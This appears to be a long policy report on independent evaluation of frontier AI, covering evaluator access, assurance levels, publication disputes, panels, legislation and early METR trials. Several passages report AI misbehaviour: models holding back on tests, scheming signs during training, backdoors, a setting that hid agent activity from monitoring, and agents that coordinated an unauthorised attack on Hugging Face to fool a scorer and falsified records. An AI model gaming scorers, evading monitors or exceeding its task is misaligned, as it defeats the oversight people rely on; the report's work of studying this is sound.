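The pilot's contracts would also have to specify what evaluators may see, which depends on the claim they are checking. An outsider with an ordinary account can show that a chatbot gives dangerous answers, but cannot learn how a company's staff use an unreleased model. Deeper access supports stronger conclusions, but it exposes more trade secrets and takes more staff time. Panel members face the added difficulty that other people select the evidence they read.

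### From the public product to the company's own systems

The table lists six kinds of access, roughly from the shallowest to the deepest.

| What evaluators can examine | A conclusion it permits | A conclusion it cannot support |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | Users can get harmful answers from it today | The underlying model lacks a dangerous ability |
| An early test version | The developer has a flaw to fix before release | The released product will behave the same way |
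| A version with safeguards removed | The model could help an attacker if its safeguards failed | The safeguards rarely fail |
| The model's reasoning, internal signals and weights | The model held back on a test it could have passed | The company uses the model safely |
| Training records | Training rewarded the model for cheating | The records are complete |
| Staff and internal systems | The company's monitoring misses some activity | Nobody is hiding a project |

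Shallow access is sometimes the right kind. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models* recommends accessing a system the way its users do, so that the test reflects real conditions. But a refusal in such a test may come from a filter, and someone who gets past the filter may be able to get the answer from the model.

Access to an early version of the model lets evaluators report a flaw while the developer can still fix it, but their results can go out of date before launch. Brundage and colleagues point out that a new tool, a looser filter or a different system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) can change the risk even if the model stays the same.

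To learn what an attacker could do if the safeguards failed, evaluators need a "helpful-only" version of the model, which the developer has not trained to refuse. In the chemical weapons example, testing this version would show whether the model can explain the hardest step. The 300 attempts on the protected version show how well the safeguards keep users from getting that explanation.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of access. With black-box access, evaluators see only what goes into the model and what comes out, sometimes including its written reasoning. Grey-box access adds limited access to the inside, so evaluators may, for example, see the probability the model gives to each possible next word or train the model further on their own data. White-box access lets them inspect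 and change the signals inside the model as it works.

Seeing the probabilities a model assigns to possible answers can save evaluators a lot of testing. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering each of 100 multiple-choice questions correctly. If evaluators draw one answer per question, the score varies between runs with a standard deviation of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or about 5 percentage points. Reading the probabilities gives them the 60% directly. Sharing these probabilities is a risk for the developer, however, because an outsider may be able to use them to work out details of the model's size and design.

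Training records can reveal problems that are hidden in the finished model. GovAI reports that during one stage of OpenAI's o3 training, the rate at which the model mentioned being evaluated rose from 2% to over 20%. Signs of scheming can also increase during training and then disappear from view, so an evaluator who sees only the final version could miss them.

### Access levels and the EU's code of practice

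Evaluators also need information and time. Charnock and colleagues divide the information into four subjects: the training data, the set-up of the product, the developer's own test results, and its safeguards. They then combine model access, information and time into three levels:

- **AL1:** black-box access, including a helpful-only version and the model's written reasoning, with basic information on most subjects and at least 20 business days.
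- **AL2:** everything in AL1, plus grey-box access and a detailed account of how the developer ran its own tests.
- **AL3:** everything in AL2, plus white-box access, a detailed breakdown of the training data, the developer's full test reports and more than 20 business days.

The levels are meant to make the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI more concrete. Developers who sign the code commit to giving outside evaluators "appropriate" access, which can mean best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match these three standards to AL1, AL2 and AL3. On their reading, AL1 is the least a signatory may offer, and companies could already provide AL2 without significant security risks. They acknowledge that the code can be read in other ways. The code is more specific about time, with at least 20 business days considered appropriate for most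 evaluations.

A developer can't fully make up for limited model access by giving evaluators more time, or the reverse. Evaluators who spend a month on ordinary prompting may still miss a backdoor (a hidden trigger that sets off harmful behaviour), and white-box access is not much use to a team that has three days.

### How far can readers trust the conclusion?

Access levels (ALs) describe what a developer provides, while the four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that Brundage and colleagues propose describe how much confidence an audit justifies. AL2 and AAL-2 are therefore different things. The estimates in the table date from January 2026.

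| Level | Time and access | What auditors could still miss | Rough cost | Feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; several versions of one system and some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems | $300,000 to $600,000 | Now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, internal safety documents and interviews across departments | Problems in areas they did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
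| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access and authority to examine anything | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI, with AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. An AAL-1 auditor might report finding no evidence, in three weeks of tests, that a system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack. An AAL-2 auditor might report having repeated the company's own tests and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure.

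The dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 were based on the assumption that large investments would begin soon, and the cost figures are rough guesses. Apollo Research's four-month pilot at OpenAI is long enough for AAL-2, but that level also requires evidence about how managers make decisions.

A panel cannot raise the assurance level of the evidence it receives. If five experts review evidence from three weeks of AAL-1 work, they still cannot rule out an undisclosed model. Their verdict should therefore state the assurance level of the evidence.

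### What do outsiders get in practice?

Outside evaluators often get much less time than the code suggests. They had a week or less with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and about a week with Claude Sonnet 4. In 2026, SecureBio had four days with OpenAI's Astra. Charnock and colleagues surveyed the public record in January 2026 and found no frontier developer that had given evaluators more than 20 business days.

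In one to three weeks, evaluators can run existing tests and find obvious flaws, but they usually lack time to design new tests or repeat ones that went wrong. This is a judgement based on how evaluators work. Short deadlines plausibly do harm, but the size of that harm is unknown because no experiment has compared similar teams given a week and a month with the same model.

Evaluators' access to models is also limited. Brundage and colleagues found that most evaluators had only the same access as the public. Charnock and colleagues knew of no case in which outsiders had tried white-box methods on a frontier company's closed model. Researchers have used these methods on open models, whose weights anyone can download, and found harmful behaviour that prompting missed. This is good evidence that black-box tests can give false reassurance.

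Evaluators often have to take a developer's word about its own results. In one case, OpenAI told METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results, which is much weaker evidence than the results themselves.

Even outside evaluators who work on site can get too little access. METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. According to Reuters, they needed six days over three visits, and received a more complete set of records only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. GovAI adds that the investigators could not question the model involved. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

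These examples come from companies that gave evaluators access, so the industry as a whole probably allows less. More access would not solve every problem, either. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that results vary more as evaluators move from single models to whole systems and groups of agents.

### Working inside the company

GovAI's paper on embedded assessment, which Charnock also led, sets out seven questions that developers and evaluators should settle before anyone starts work inside the company.

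| Question | Main options | What GovAI recommends |
|---|---|---|
| What can evaluators examine? | Monitoring of the company's own AI agents, limits on those agents, model alignment | All three as a minimum |
| How do they gather information? | Systems, staff, documents | All three, with the access that comparable employees have |
| How long do they stay? | A fixed period, until the work is done, continuously | Continuously |
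| When do assessments happen? | When the developer chooses, on a schedule, after set events, unannounced | Continuously, with extra investigations after incidents or major changes |
| What are the terms? | Access, security, independence, legal protection | Agreement on all four in advance |
| What does the public learn? | Anything from nothing to a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
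| Who hears about serious concerns? | Nobody in particular, a senior employee, the board, a government body | A senior employee, then the board if necessary |

The main benefit of working on site is that evaluators can investigate in more depth. They can compare written policies with what staff actually do, and follow up when something looks odd. In its pilot at Anthropic, METR found that changing one setting could hide an AI agent's activity from the company's monitoring, a flaw that an outsider would have been unlikely to notice. Working on site can also be safer than working remotely, because the developer does not have to send sensitive material over the internet.

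Developers worry most about intellectual property. Evaluators may overhear conversations or pick up know-how that would help a competitor. A company can reduce this risk by keeping evaluators away from unrelated work and requiring a waiting period before they join a rival, but it can't remove the risk because they will still remember what they learned. A source told Reuters that the information companies most want to protect can also be what evaluators need to judge a model's risk.

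Staff time is a smaller obstacle. Companies have to vet the evaluators, set up their computers and answer their questions, but they already do most of this for new employees. GovAI expects the burden to fall more heavily on evaluators, because few organisations can do the work and each embedded team leaves fewer people for other evaluations. Standard contracts and a single contact person at the company would help both sides.

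It is harder to stop embedded evaluators from gradually adopting the company's outlook. Leicht suggested rotating them to reduce this risk, and GovAI also suggests having colleagues who are not embedded review the findings. A panel could do this well, because its members could rely on the embedded team for in-depth evaluation and would never need to work inside the company themselves.

### Minimum conditions and security

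The AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, covers access as well as disclosure and time. As Charnock and colleagues describe it, evaluators need enough technical access to assess the particular characteristics they are testing. Where relevant, they should also receive:

- the system prompt
- information about the training process and data
- the developer's existing test results
- known weaknesses in the system
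- the ability to train the model further, if its users can do so.

The standard is a useful checklist, but the word "enough" leaves the amount of access largely open to negotiation. The researchers' letter on independence, which had more than 200 signatories by October 2026, also calls for broad access to the company, independent control of findings and protection from retaliation.

Other industries have security arrangements that AI companies can copy. Banks give visiting inspectors from the European Central Bank a lockable office and read-only access to their systems. In American patent cases, experts may read the other side's source code on a secured computer but cannot take copies away, and every inspection is logged. An AI developer could run background checks on evaluators, issue them with company laptops, limit each person's access to what their task requires, and record which files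 they open.

Excessive controls on evaluators can undermine their assessment. Reuters reports that companies have discussed having employees observe embedded evaluators. An engineer may be less willing to describe a safety problem while a colleague listens. If the developer also controls the evaluators' notes, it can see which suspicions they are pursuing.

Evaluators also need to keep their test questions private, because a company that can read them could train its next model to answer them. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that people cannot fully trust an evaluation that protects only the developer's privacy. One remedy is a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer where the tests can run on the model without either side seeing the other's material. According to Brundage and colleagues, Anthropic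 and AISI have tried this, but only with small systems that were not in normal use.

Evaluators also need protection, because they have to do things a developer would normally forbid, such as trying to get weapons advice. Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024) reports that speakers at a workshop that year called for "safe harbors". In a legal safe harbour, the developer promises not to sue over good-faith work within an agreed scope. A technical safe harbour stops the developer from suspending the evaluators' accounts.

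The contract should also preserve any right to report wrongdoing to the authorities and say what happens if a court demands the evaluators' records. In one case, a US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. A panel's contracts should extend these protections to its members, who could face legal threats over a critical verdict even if they never used the model themselves.

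### When evidence is missing

Evaluators must be free to report missing evidence as a finding. Otherwise a developer could withhold its worst results and receive a verdict based on the rest. Financial auditors who cannot get enough evidence qualify their opinion or decline to give one. Brundage and colleagues would go further. They would have AI auditors draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without adequate justification, and would include a fair process for settling disputes.

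A developer's refusal to share its test records is stronger evidence of inadequate safeguards if developers with good safeguards rarely refuse. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a developer's safeguards are inadequate. If developers with good safeguards withhold their records 10% of the time and those with inadequate safeguards withhold them 70% of the time, a refusal raises that chance to 88%. If both groups often withhold records to protect trade secrets, say 80% and 90% of the time respectively, the chance rises only to 53%.

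When a developer refuses to share material, the panel should ask why and whether competitors have provided the same material. Besides "meets the standard" and "does not meet the standard", the panel needs a third verdict of "insufficient evidence". Its report should list what the panel asked for and did not get, so that the developer cannot present this third verdict as a near pass.

### What does a panel need to see?

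Most panel members can do their work without using the model. The standards above are for people who test or audit, so a panel would have to adapt them.

The testers would handle the raw material inside the company or in another secure place. An editor who works for the standing body and took no part in the tests would turn it into the evidence pack that every panel member receives. The pack's contents could start from the standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities proposed in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), which includes what the tests measure, how the developer ran them and how the results affected its decisions. The pack should also contain the testers' access terms, any refused requests and the developer's reply.

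Some evidence is too dangerous to show to the whole panel. In the chemical weapons case, somebody on the panel must read the answers that the developer marked as harmless, but the statistician does not need to. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of an audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. Two chemists with security clearance could mark the answers separately in a secure room. The pack would tell the other members how often the chemists agreed with each other and with the developer, though those members would still depend on the chemists' judgment.

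Members also need a way to check that the pack is fair, and the simplest is to draw original records at random and compare them with the summary. Suppose 10 of the 298 answers the developer marked as harmless are in fact harmful. A random sample of 30 has a 66% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 80 has a 96% chance. The chemists could read all 298 answers, but sampling would be essential for a case with 100,000 records. The standing body must draw the sample, because a developer could choose records it knows have no errors.

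Sampling cannot find records that the developer left out of the archive. The editor should therefore compare the number of test runs in the computer logs with the number in the archive, and check that the model in the tests is the one the claim describes. The testers should also be able to write to the panel directly about anything they think the pack omits. At OpenAI, the investigators noticed gaps in the records that a panel would probably have missed if it had seen only a finished summary.

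Even an honest editor can influence a verdict by choosing which results to put first. The developer and the red-teamers should each be able to add a few documents that the editor left out, and panel members should be able to ask for more evidence before giving their final rating. For a few cases, two editors could prepare separate evidence packs from the same raw material for different panels. If those panels disagree more often than panels that read identical packs, the choice of editor is affecting the verdicts.

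## Who publishes the findings, and what do they lead to?

A panel's sound judgement can have little effect if the developer edits, delays or ignores its report. In 2026, developers and evaluators argued mainly about developers' edits to reports.

### The dispute over publication

In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that outside evaluators should be free to publish key findings "without editorial control". A few days later, OpenAI promised evaluators "editorial independence". On 13 October, Reuters reported that both companies had since sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared reports would reveal trade secrets. Two people who knew about the talks said the companies were still asking for strict editorial control on 5 October. One person said Anthropic's position towards some evaluators appeared to have changed by 8 October.

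Both companies disputed this account. Anthropic said the account did not fit all of its discussions. It said evaluators it already knew would control their methods, conclusions and publications, while new firms would need its approval until they had learned how its models work and built a relationship with the company. OpenAI said it did not want to approve the full text of reports. It said it would redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. OpenAI had applied a stricter rule in June, when METR (2026) disclosed that the company's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol.

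On 15 October, Anthropic announced that METR had begun work with employee-like access. Under the terms Reuters described, six METR staff have company computers and office space but cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may question the redactions publicly but not reveal what they cover.

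Other evaluators get less access and less freedom to publish. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need its approval to publish. SecureBio started in that tier by reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterwards. A trial period is reasonable for a company about to share its secrets, but it also gives a new evaluator a reason to avoid offending the company that decides whether to move it to a higher tier.

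### Drafting and correcting the report

The panel's own editor should write the draft, and dissenting members should write their own dissents. Otherwise a chair who wants to avoid conflict could reduce a serious objection to "some members had reservations".

Evaluators can also soften a report without anyone telling them to. METR acknowledged in its *Frontier Risk Report* that its need for good relationships with companies affected how hard it resisted redactions, and that it sometimes held back unflattering claims. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face incident, they changed the structure, emphasis and tone of their report after hearing from OpenAI. They told readers that worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders had influenced some of their decisions. They stood by their findings, and Reuters reported that they removed nothing else that was important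 to their conclusions.

Evaluators may have to leave some evidence out of their reports. Apollo Research cannot publish what OpenAI staff tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, according to terms quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects readers from office rumours, but it also lets OpenAI block a true account that rests only on employees' memories.

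Apollo must also involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objected that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Employees are less likely to volunteer bad news if their employer knows about every conversation, so a panel's testers need private interviews and a contractual ban on retaliation.

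The developer should then check the draft for factual errors. METR sent companies a draft of the *Frontier Risk Report* a week before publication and made clear that it was giving notice, not asking for approval. A company could still present a disagreement as a correction, or change its own documents so that a criticism no longer applies. The second problem arose when Anthropic planned changes to a section of its February risk report that METR had already reviewed. In May, METR published both its original review and an updated one, explained the differences, and recommended that readers use the original (METR, 2026).

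Developers also want time to repair flaws before the public hears of them. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that this was among the seven principles OpenAI published in September. Delay makes sense for a method that defeats a safeguard, since publishing it would help attackers, but less sense for a finding that managers ignored a warning. A panel could allow ten working days for corrections and withhold only the dangerous details for longer.

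### Redaction and publication

A developer with the right to redact a report can remove evidence for a conclusion but leave the conclusion in. This happened in METR's November study of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

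Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). This is a serious argument, since a report about dangerous acceleration should not contribute to it. But METR noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust its reading of material on which other experts might disagree. A second panel with clearance could examine the same material and publish whether it agreed with METR, without revealing any of the material.

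GovAI recommends that developers have only a narrowly defined right to redact, and that evaluators state whether any redaction is material to their conclusions. Apollo's contract also rules out redacting something merely because it is unfavourable. These terms are much better than a general right of approval, but someone has to enforce them. A company that redacts a finding because it dislikes it will rarely say so, and it can cite confidentiality instead, since almost anything about an unreleased model is confidential.

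Some contracts bar evaluators from publishing findings on whole subjects. Transluce has editorial control over its report on OpenAI, but cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If Transluce finds that an internal model deceives its supervisors and no released model does, the public report will not include the finding. The unredacted version goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least some people outside the company's management will read it.

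Control over whether a report appears at all is even more powerful. Suppose a body assesses ten systems and reaches unfavourable findings on four. If developers can withdraw quietly and two of those four do, readers see eight reports, two of them unfavourable. The apparent failure rate falls from 40% to 25%, even though every published report is honest. A standing body can prevent this by announcing each case when it begins, setting a publication date, and publishing by default on that date even if the developer has not replied. It should also announce any withdrawals.

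### Who sees the full report?

Kalkar and colleagues propose several versions of each report, so that some readers can see secrets that are kept from the public. The developer and the body that oversees evaluators would receive the full report, as would a regulator or court when the developer has to correct something. People resolving a dispute would see the parts that concern it. A hospital that uses the model would learn how it performs in that hospital's work, without receiving the developer's trade secrets. Standards bodies, policymakers and the public would get anonymous trends across many evaluations, and the public would also get a structured statement of each evaluation's scope, result and limitations.

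However, the public gets the short statement, which is the hardest version to check. The quarterly reports that GovAI recommends for embedded assessments would give readers more, including the supporting evidence and any recommendations the developer has not yet addressed. A panel could publish that much detail in most cases and use the short statement only when the evidence is dangerous to publish. In either case, someone outside the developer should keep the full report so that others can later check whether the redactions were justified.

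### Disputes, retests and expiry

Kalkar and colleagues would give developers a fixed opportunity to answer a final report, either by correcting the problem or by explaining why they think the finding is wrong. A "skilled panel" that took no part in the original evaluation would review disputes about substance, and an independent fund would pay for it. A separate arbitrator would make binding decisions about access to information. Unresolved issues would stay visible in the record.

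Existing arrangements are less independent. Transluce would take a dispute first to its contact at OpenAI, then to the company's executives and the Safety and Security Committee, though it can go directly to the committee if necessary. The committee is independent of management but is part of the organisation under review.

A second review can also favour the developer, because developers will appeal only against findings they dislike. If the second panel's decision replaced the first's, appealing would be much like consulting several panels and publishing the most favourable verdict. Both findings should stay on the record, with an explanation of why they differ. Testers and dissenting panel members should also be able to request a review of a favourable finding.

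After the developer fixes a problem, the evaluators test again. Kalkar and colleagues want the original report to describe what evidence would show that the fix worked, so that neither side can change the standard later. They also want retests to look for related faults, since training a model to refuse one kind of request may change how it handles others. A developer could game the retest by training the model to refuse the exact requests in the report, so the testers need new ones. The body should publish failed retests along with the successful one.

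Every finding eventually goes out of date, so Kalkar and colleagues would tie each one to a specific version and use. METR similarly limited its conclusion about low catastrophic risk to Anthropic's models as of 15 July, but its review did not appear until 5 November, nearly four months later.

This is a practical problem because the leading companies release models about two months apart on average, according to Kalkar and colleagues. At that rate, an assessment that covers only the newest model and is published on its release day stays current for about two months. Yearly assessments would therefore cover the newest model for a sixth of the year, and half-yearly ones for a third. Findings about a company's procedures can last longer if the company keeps following those procedures. A finding can also expire while the model stays the same, for example if researchers discover that the test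 misses an important kind of attack.

### Should a finding trigger anything?

Kalkar and colleagues hold that findings are "evidence, not verdicts". Evaluators would establish what a system does, and regulators, courts, insurers and buyers would decide what to do about it. A panel that followed this principle would judge whether the evidence supports a developer's claim, but would not decide whether the developer may release the model.

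This division makes sense because an insurer and a regulator may reasonably respond differently to the same finding, and because panel members would come under much more pressure if their vote alone could stop a valuable product.

Developers can ignore a finding that has no consequences. In the Gujarat experiment, accurate audits went to a regulator that could fine or close factories. Frontier AI evaluators usually report to the company itself and to a public that can do little. METR found that Anthropic was advancing its models roughly twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who wrote after the finding that, on her reading, the company had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. Although METR's finding mattered, Anthropic would decide whether it had crossed the threshold,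 and McCandlish promised that the company would soon publish its own analysis of where it stood against that policy.

GovAI proposes that evaluators take serious concerns first to a senior employee, then to the board or a body such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The developer would also publish which recommendations it planned to adopt and its progress on them. As the practice matured, evaluators would take particularly serious concerns to a government body if everything else had failed. Only this last step takes the decision away from the company, and it is useful only if the government has the power and expertise to act.

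A panel can follow Kalkar and colleagues' principle without being easy to ignore. The contract could require the developer's board to read any unfavourable finding before approving a release, and to publish its reasons if it goes ahead. The panel would still not decide on the release, but the directors could not later claim they were unaware of the finding.

### What the law requires

Few laws yet specify what must follow from an evaluation. The table summarises the main measures in force or under discussion, as described by Kalkar and colleagues and GovAI.

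| Measure | Status | Main provision |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted in July 2026 | Large frontier developers must have an independent audit every year from 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Accounts conflict | The state designates qualified verification organisations, but developers need not use them |
| California AB 1405 | Reported as enacted in September 2026 | AI auditors must register with the state by 2029 |
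| EU code of practice | Applies to developers that sign it | Qualified, independent external evaluators must conduct model evaluations |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in Congress in July 2026 | Licensed organisations would assess very large developers every six months |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A proposal to lawmakers | The government would act only on a finding of imminent catastrophic risk |

The Illinois law is the firmest of the American measures because developers cannot opt out. Its auditors must be competent and financially independent of the developers, but the law names no authority to approve them. The auditors will check whether a developer complies with the law's requirements, such as publishing a safety framework. A developer could therefore pass the audit even if a panel would reject its claims about a particular safeguard.

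Kalkar and colleagues list SB 813 as enacted in September 2026. The AI Frontiers essay on liability insurance reports that the bill failed, but the essay was already online on 1 September and describes different terms. It says the attorney general would have accredited private organisations, and developers that met their standards would have gained protection from lawsuits. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the Government Operations Agency designates organisations that show expertise, independence and documented methods. Legislators may have revived the bill in a weaker form, but its status needs checking against the California legislature's record.

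The FRONTIER Act would go furthest in getting findings to officials, because the licensed organisations would report to federal overseers. An earlier draft of the federal proposal would have protected these organisations from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. Such protection would make evaluators less afraid to publish criticism, but it would also make it harder for anyone harmed by a careless evaluation to win compensation.

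Anthropic's draft would permit action only if an evaluation found an imminent risk, from an AI-enabled biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control of a model, that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. Kalkar and colleagues object that this puts the developer's priorities ahead of more common harms. The word "imminent" is also a problem, because evaluators usually find weaknesses that someone might exploit at an unknown time. This threshold might suit an emergency order to stop using a model, but a government would need much lower thresholds to require a repair or a second test.

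### How a panel should state its result

The public statement has to be short enough that people will read it and specific enough that a company cannot exaggerate its findings. The imaginary example below uses the five members' final ratings from the chemical weapons case. It assumes the panel decided in advance to confirm a claim only if the average probability of exceeding the limit was 5% or less, and to reject it if the average was above 50%.

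> The panel found insufficient evidence to confirm the claim that, if untrained people made 1,000 determined attempts to get usable help with a chemical weapon from Model A, no more than 10 would succeed. This result applies only to version 3.2 with the filters and system prompt in public use on 1 March 2027, and not to products that other companies build on the model. The evidence, from three weeks of work at assurance level AAL-1, was the developer's test design, records of 300 attempts and a red-team report. The panel did not assess attempts in languages other than English, attempts by trained chemists, or whether the model recognised the test, and the developer declined to share figures on how often its monitoring catches misuse. The five members put the probability that more than 10 attempts would succeed at 10%, 20%, 25%, 40% and 95%, an average of 38%, and their median best guess was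 7 successes. Four members thought the claim more likely true than false. The fifth, a chemist, would have rejected it because she judged 12 of the 300 recorded answers harmful, while the developer counted two. Two chemists from outside the panel will mark the disputed answers again. The developer saw the draft ten working days before publication, and the panel corrected two factual errors. The developer also redacted the wording of the test requests, which did not affect the result, and must publish its response within 30 days. The result expires on 1 September 2027, or earlier if the developer changes the model, filters, system prompt or tools, if someone publishes a way to defeat the safeguards, or if the panel learns that its evidence was wrong or incomplete.

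The contract should require the developer to quote the result and the system description together whenever it mentions the review. Without that rule, the developer could announce that four out of five independent experts thought its safeguards probably met the standard, which would be true but badly misleading.

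## What have the first trials shown?

No panel appears to have issued a statement like that one about a real system. The closest completed work is three assessments by METR in 2026: one person's tests inside Anthropic, a six-day investigation inside OpenAI, and a review of Anthropic's argument that its models posed little risk. Connecticut and the European Union have created official schemes, but Connecticut's does not start until October 2027. Two small experiments with panels have been planned, but only the plans are known.

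### One tester at Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic in March 2026 was the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems, according to GovAI. One METR employee, David Rein, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor and restrict its own AI agents. METR's *Red-Teaming Anthropic's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave him substantial access to internal systems and information, and that its staff answered his questions throughout.

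Rein found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic had fixed by the time METR announced the exercise. METR judged that none of them severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its Opus 4.6 model. Anthropic received his 26-page report, and some of his METR colleagues received a redacted version. METR at first published only a short notice, then released more detail in May.

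The exercise covered only part of Anthropic's defences, and the results depended on one person's skills and habits. Even a rough estimate of how much he missed would have required a second tester, working separately. If one tester finds 10 weaknesses and a second finds 8, including 4 of the first tester's 10, the second has found 40% of the first tester's list. If that is also the second tester's chance of finding any other weakness, the system has about 8 / 0.4 = 20 weaknesses. The two testers have found 14 between them, which leaves about six. The true number will be higher if both testers tend to look in the same places.

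### Six days at OpenAI

METR's second trial inside a company was the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR worked with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was under contract to METR. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) lists seven questions that they agreed with OpenAI on 29 July:

- which models took part
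- what instructions the agents had
- what they did, and in what order
- how they reasoned
- whether they tried to hide their actions
- whether they worked together
- whether the test they were taking contributed to their behaviour.

OpenAI asked for the last question. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and repairs. It set the period under investigation at 26 June to 13 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July, and almost all the records date from those days.

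The day before the agreement, METR had published a list of questions that a thorough outside investigation should answer. The agreement did not cover three of them, all relevant to judging whether the incident could happen again: whether it was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour.

The investigators received a copy of the agents' message board, which had about 1.2 million entries, and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and written reasoning. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves.

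The investigators concluded that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible as set, so they looked for ways to fool the automated scorer. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined in anyway. Agents had also falsified some entries in about 7% of the transcripts, although the cases the investigators found were small tests.

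### How the evidence changed the account

On the first two visits, the investigators worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third, they received an overlapping set of 1,196, chosen by a simple rule meant to capture every agent that had used the message board. They revised their report significantly after each return visit. For example, they had thought that a name in the messages referred to a project phase, but learned on the third visit that it belonged to an agent that had organised much of the work. A panel that judged the case after the first visit would have relied on transcripts the developer had selected and a mistaken account of who was coordinating the agents.

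The investigators also checked whether the larger set was complete. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. A panel's evidence pack needs sampling of this kind. However, the check could not find messages that agents had sent by other routes, and the investigators could not rule out that agents had altered the board before OpenAI copied it.

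Nobody could have read all this material in six days. Many of the transcripts ran to several million tokens, which are pieces of text averaging about three quarters of a word. Even at one million tokens each, one person would need more than 30 working years to read 1,300 transcripts. AI agents did much of the analysis, using free OpenAI credits worth about $400,000, twice the members' fees for the 20 panel cases in the earlier estimate.

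The agents doing the analysis ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that also ran about 5% of the agents in the attack. They often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying, and one invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators saw no specific case of lying but were not confident that they would have noticed it. Checking a sample with another developer's model would have helped, but OpenAI would have had to show its records to a competitor's system. An open model running on OpenAI's own computers could avoid that problem.

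### Agreeing with a conclusion but not the argument

In its October trial, METR reviewed a written safety argument, the misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report. The report runs to 186 pages and covers three dangers: misaligned models in high-stakes settings, AI that automates research, and chemical and biological weapons, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a guide on the forum LessWrong. METR's reviewers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, had seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version. These made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

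Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence. In May, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) had similarly found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low.

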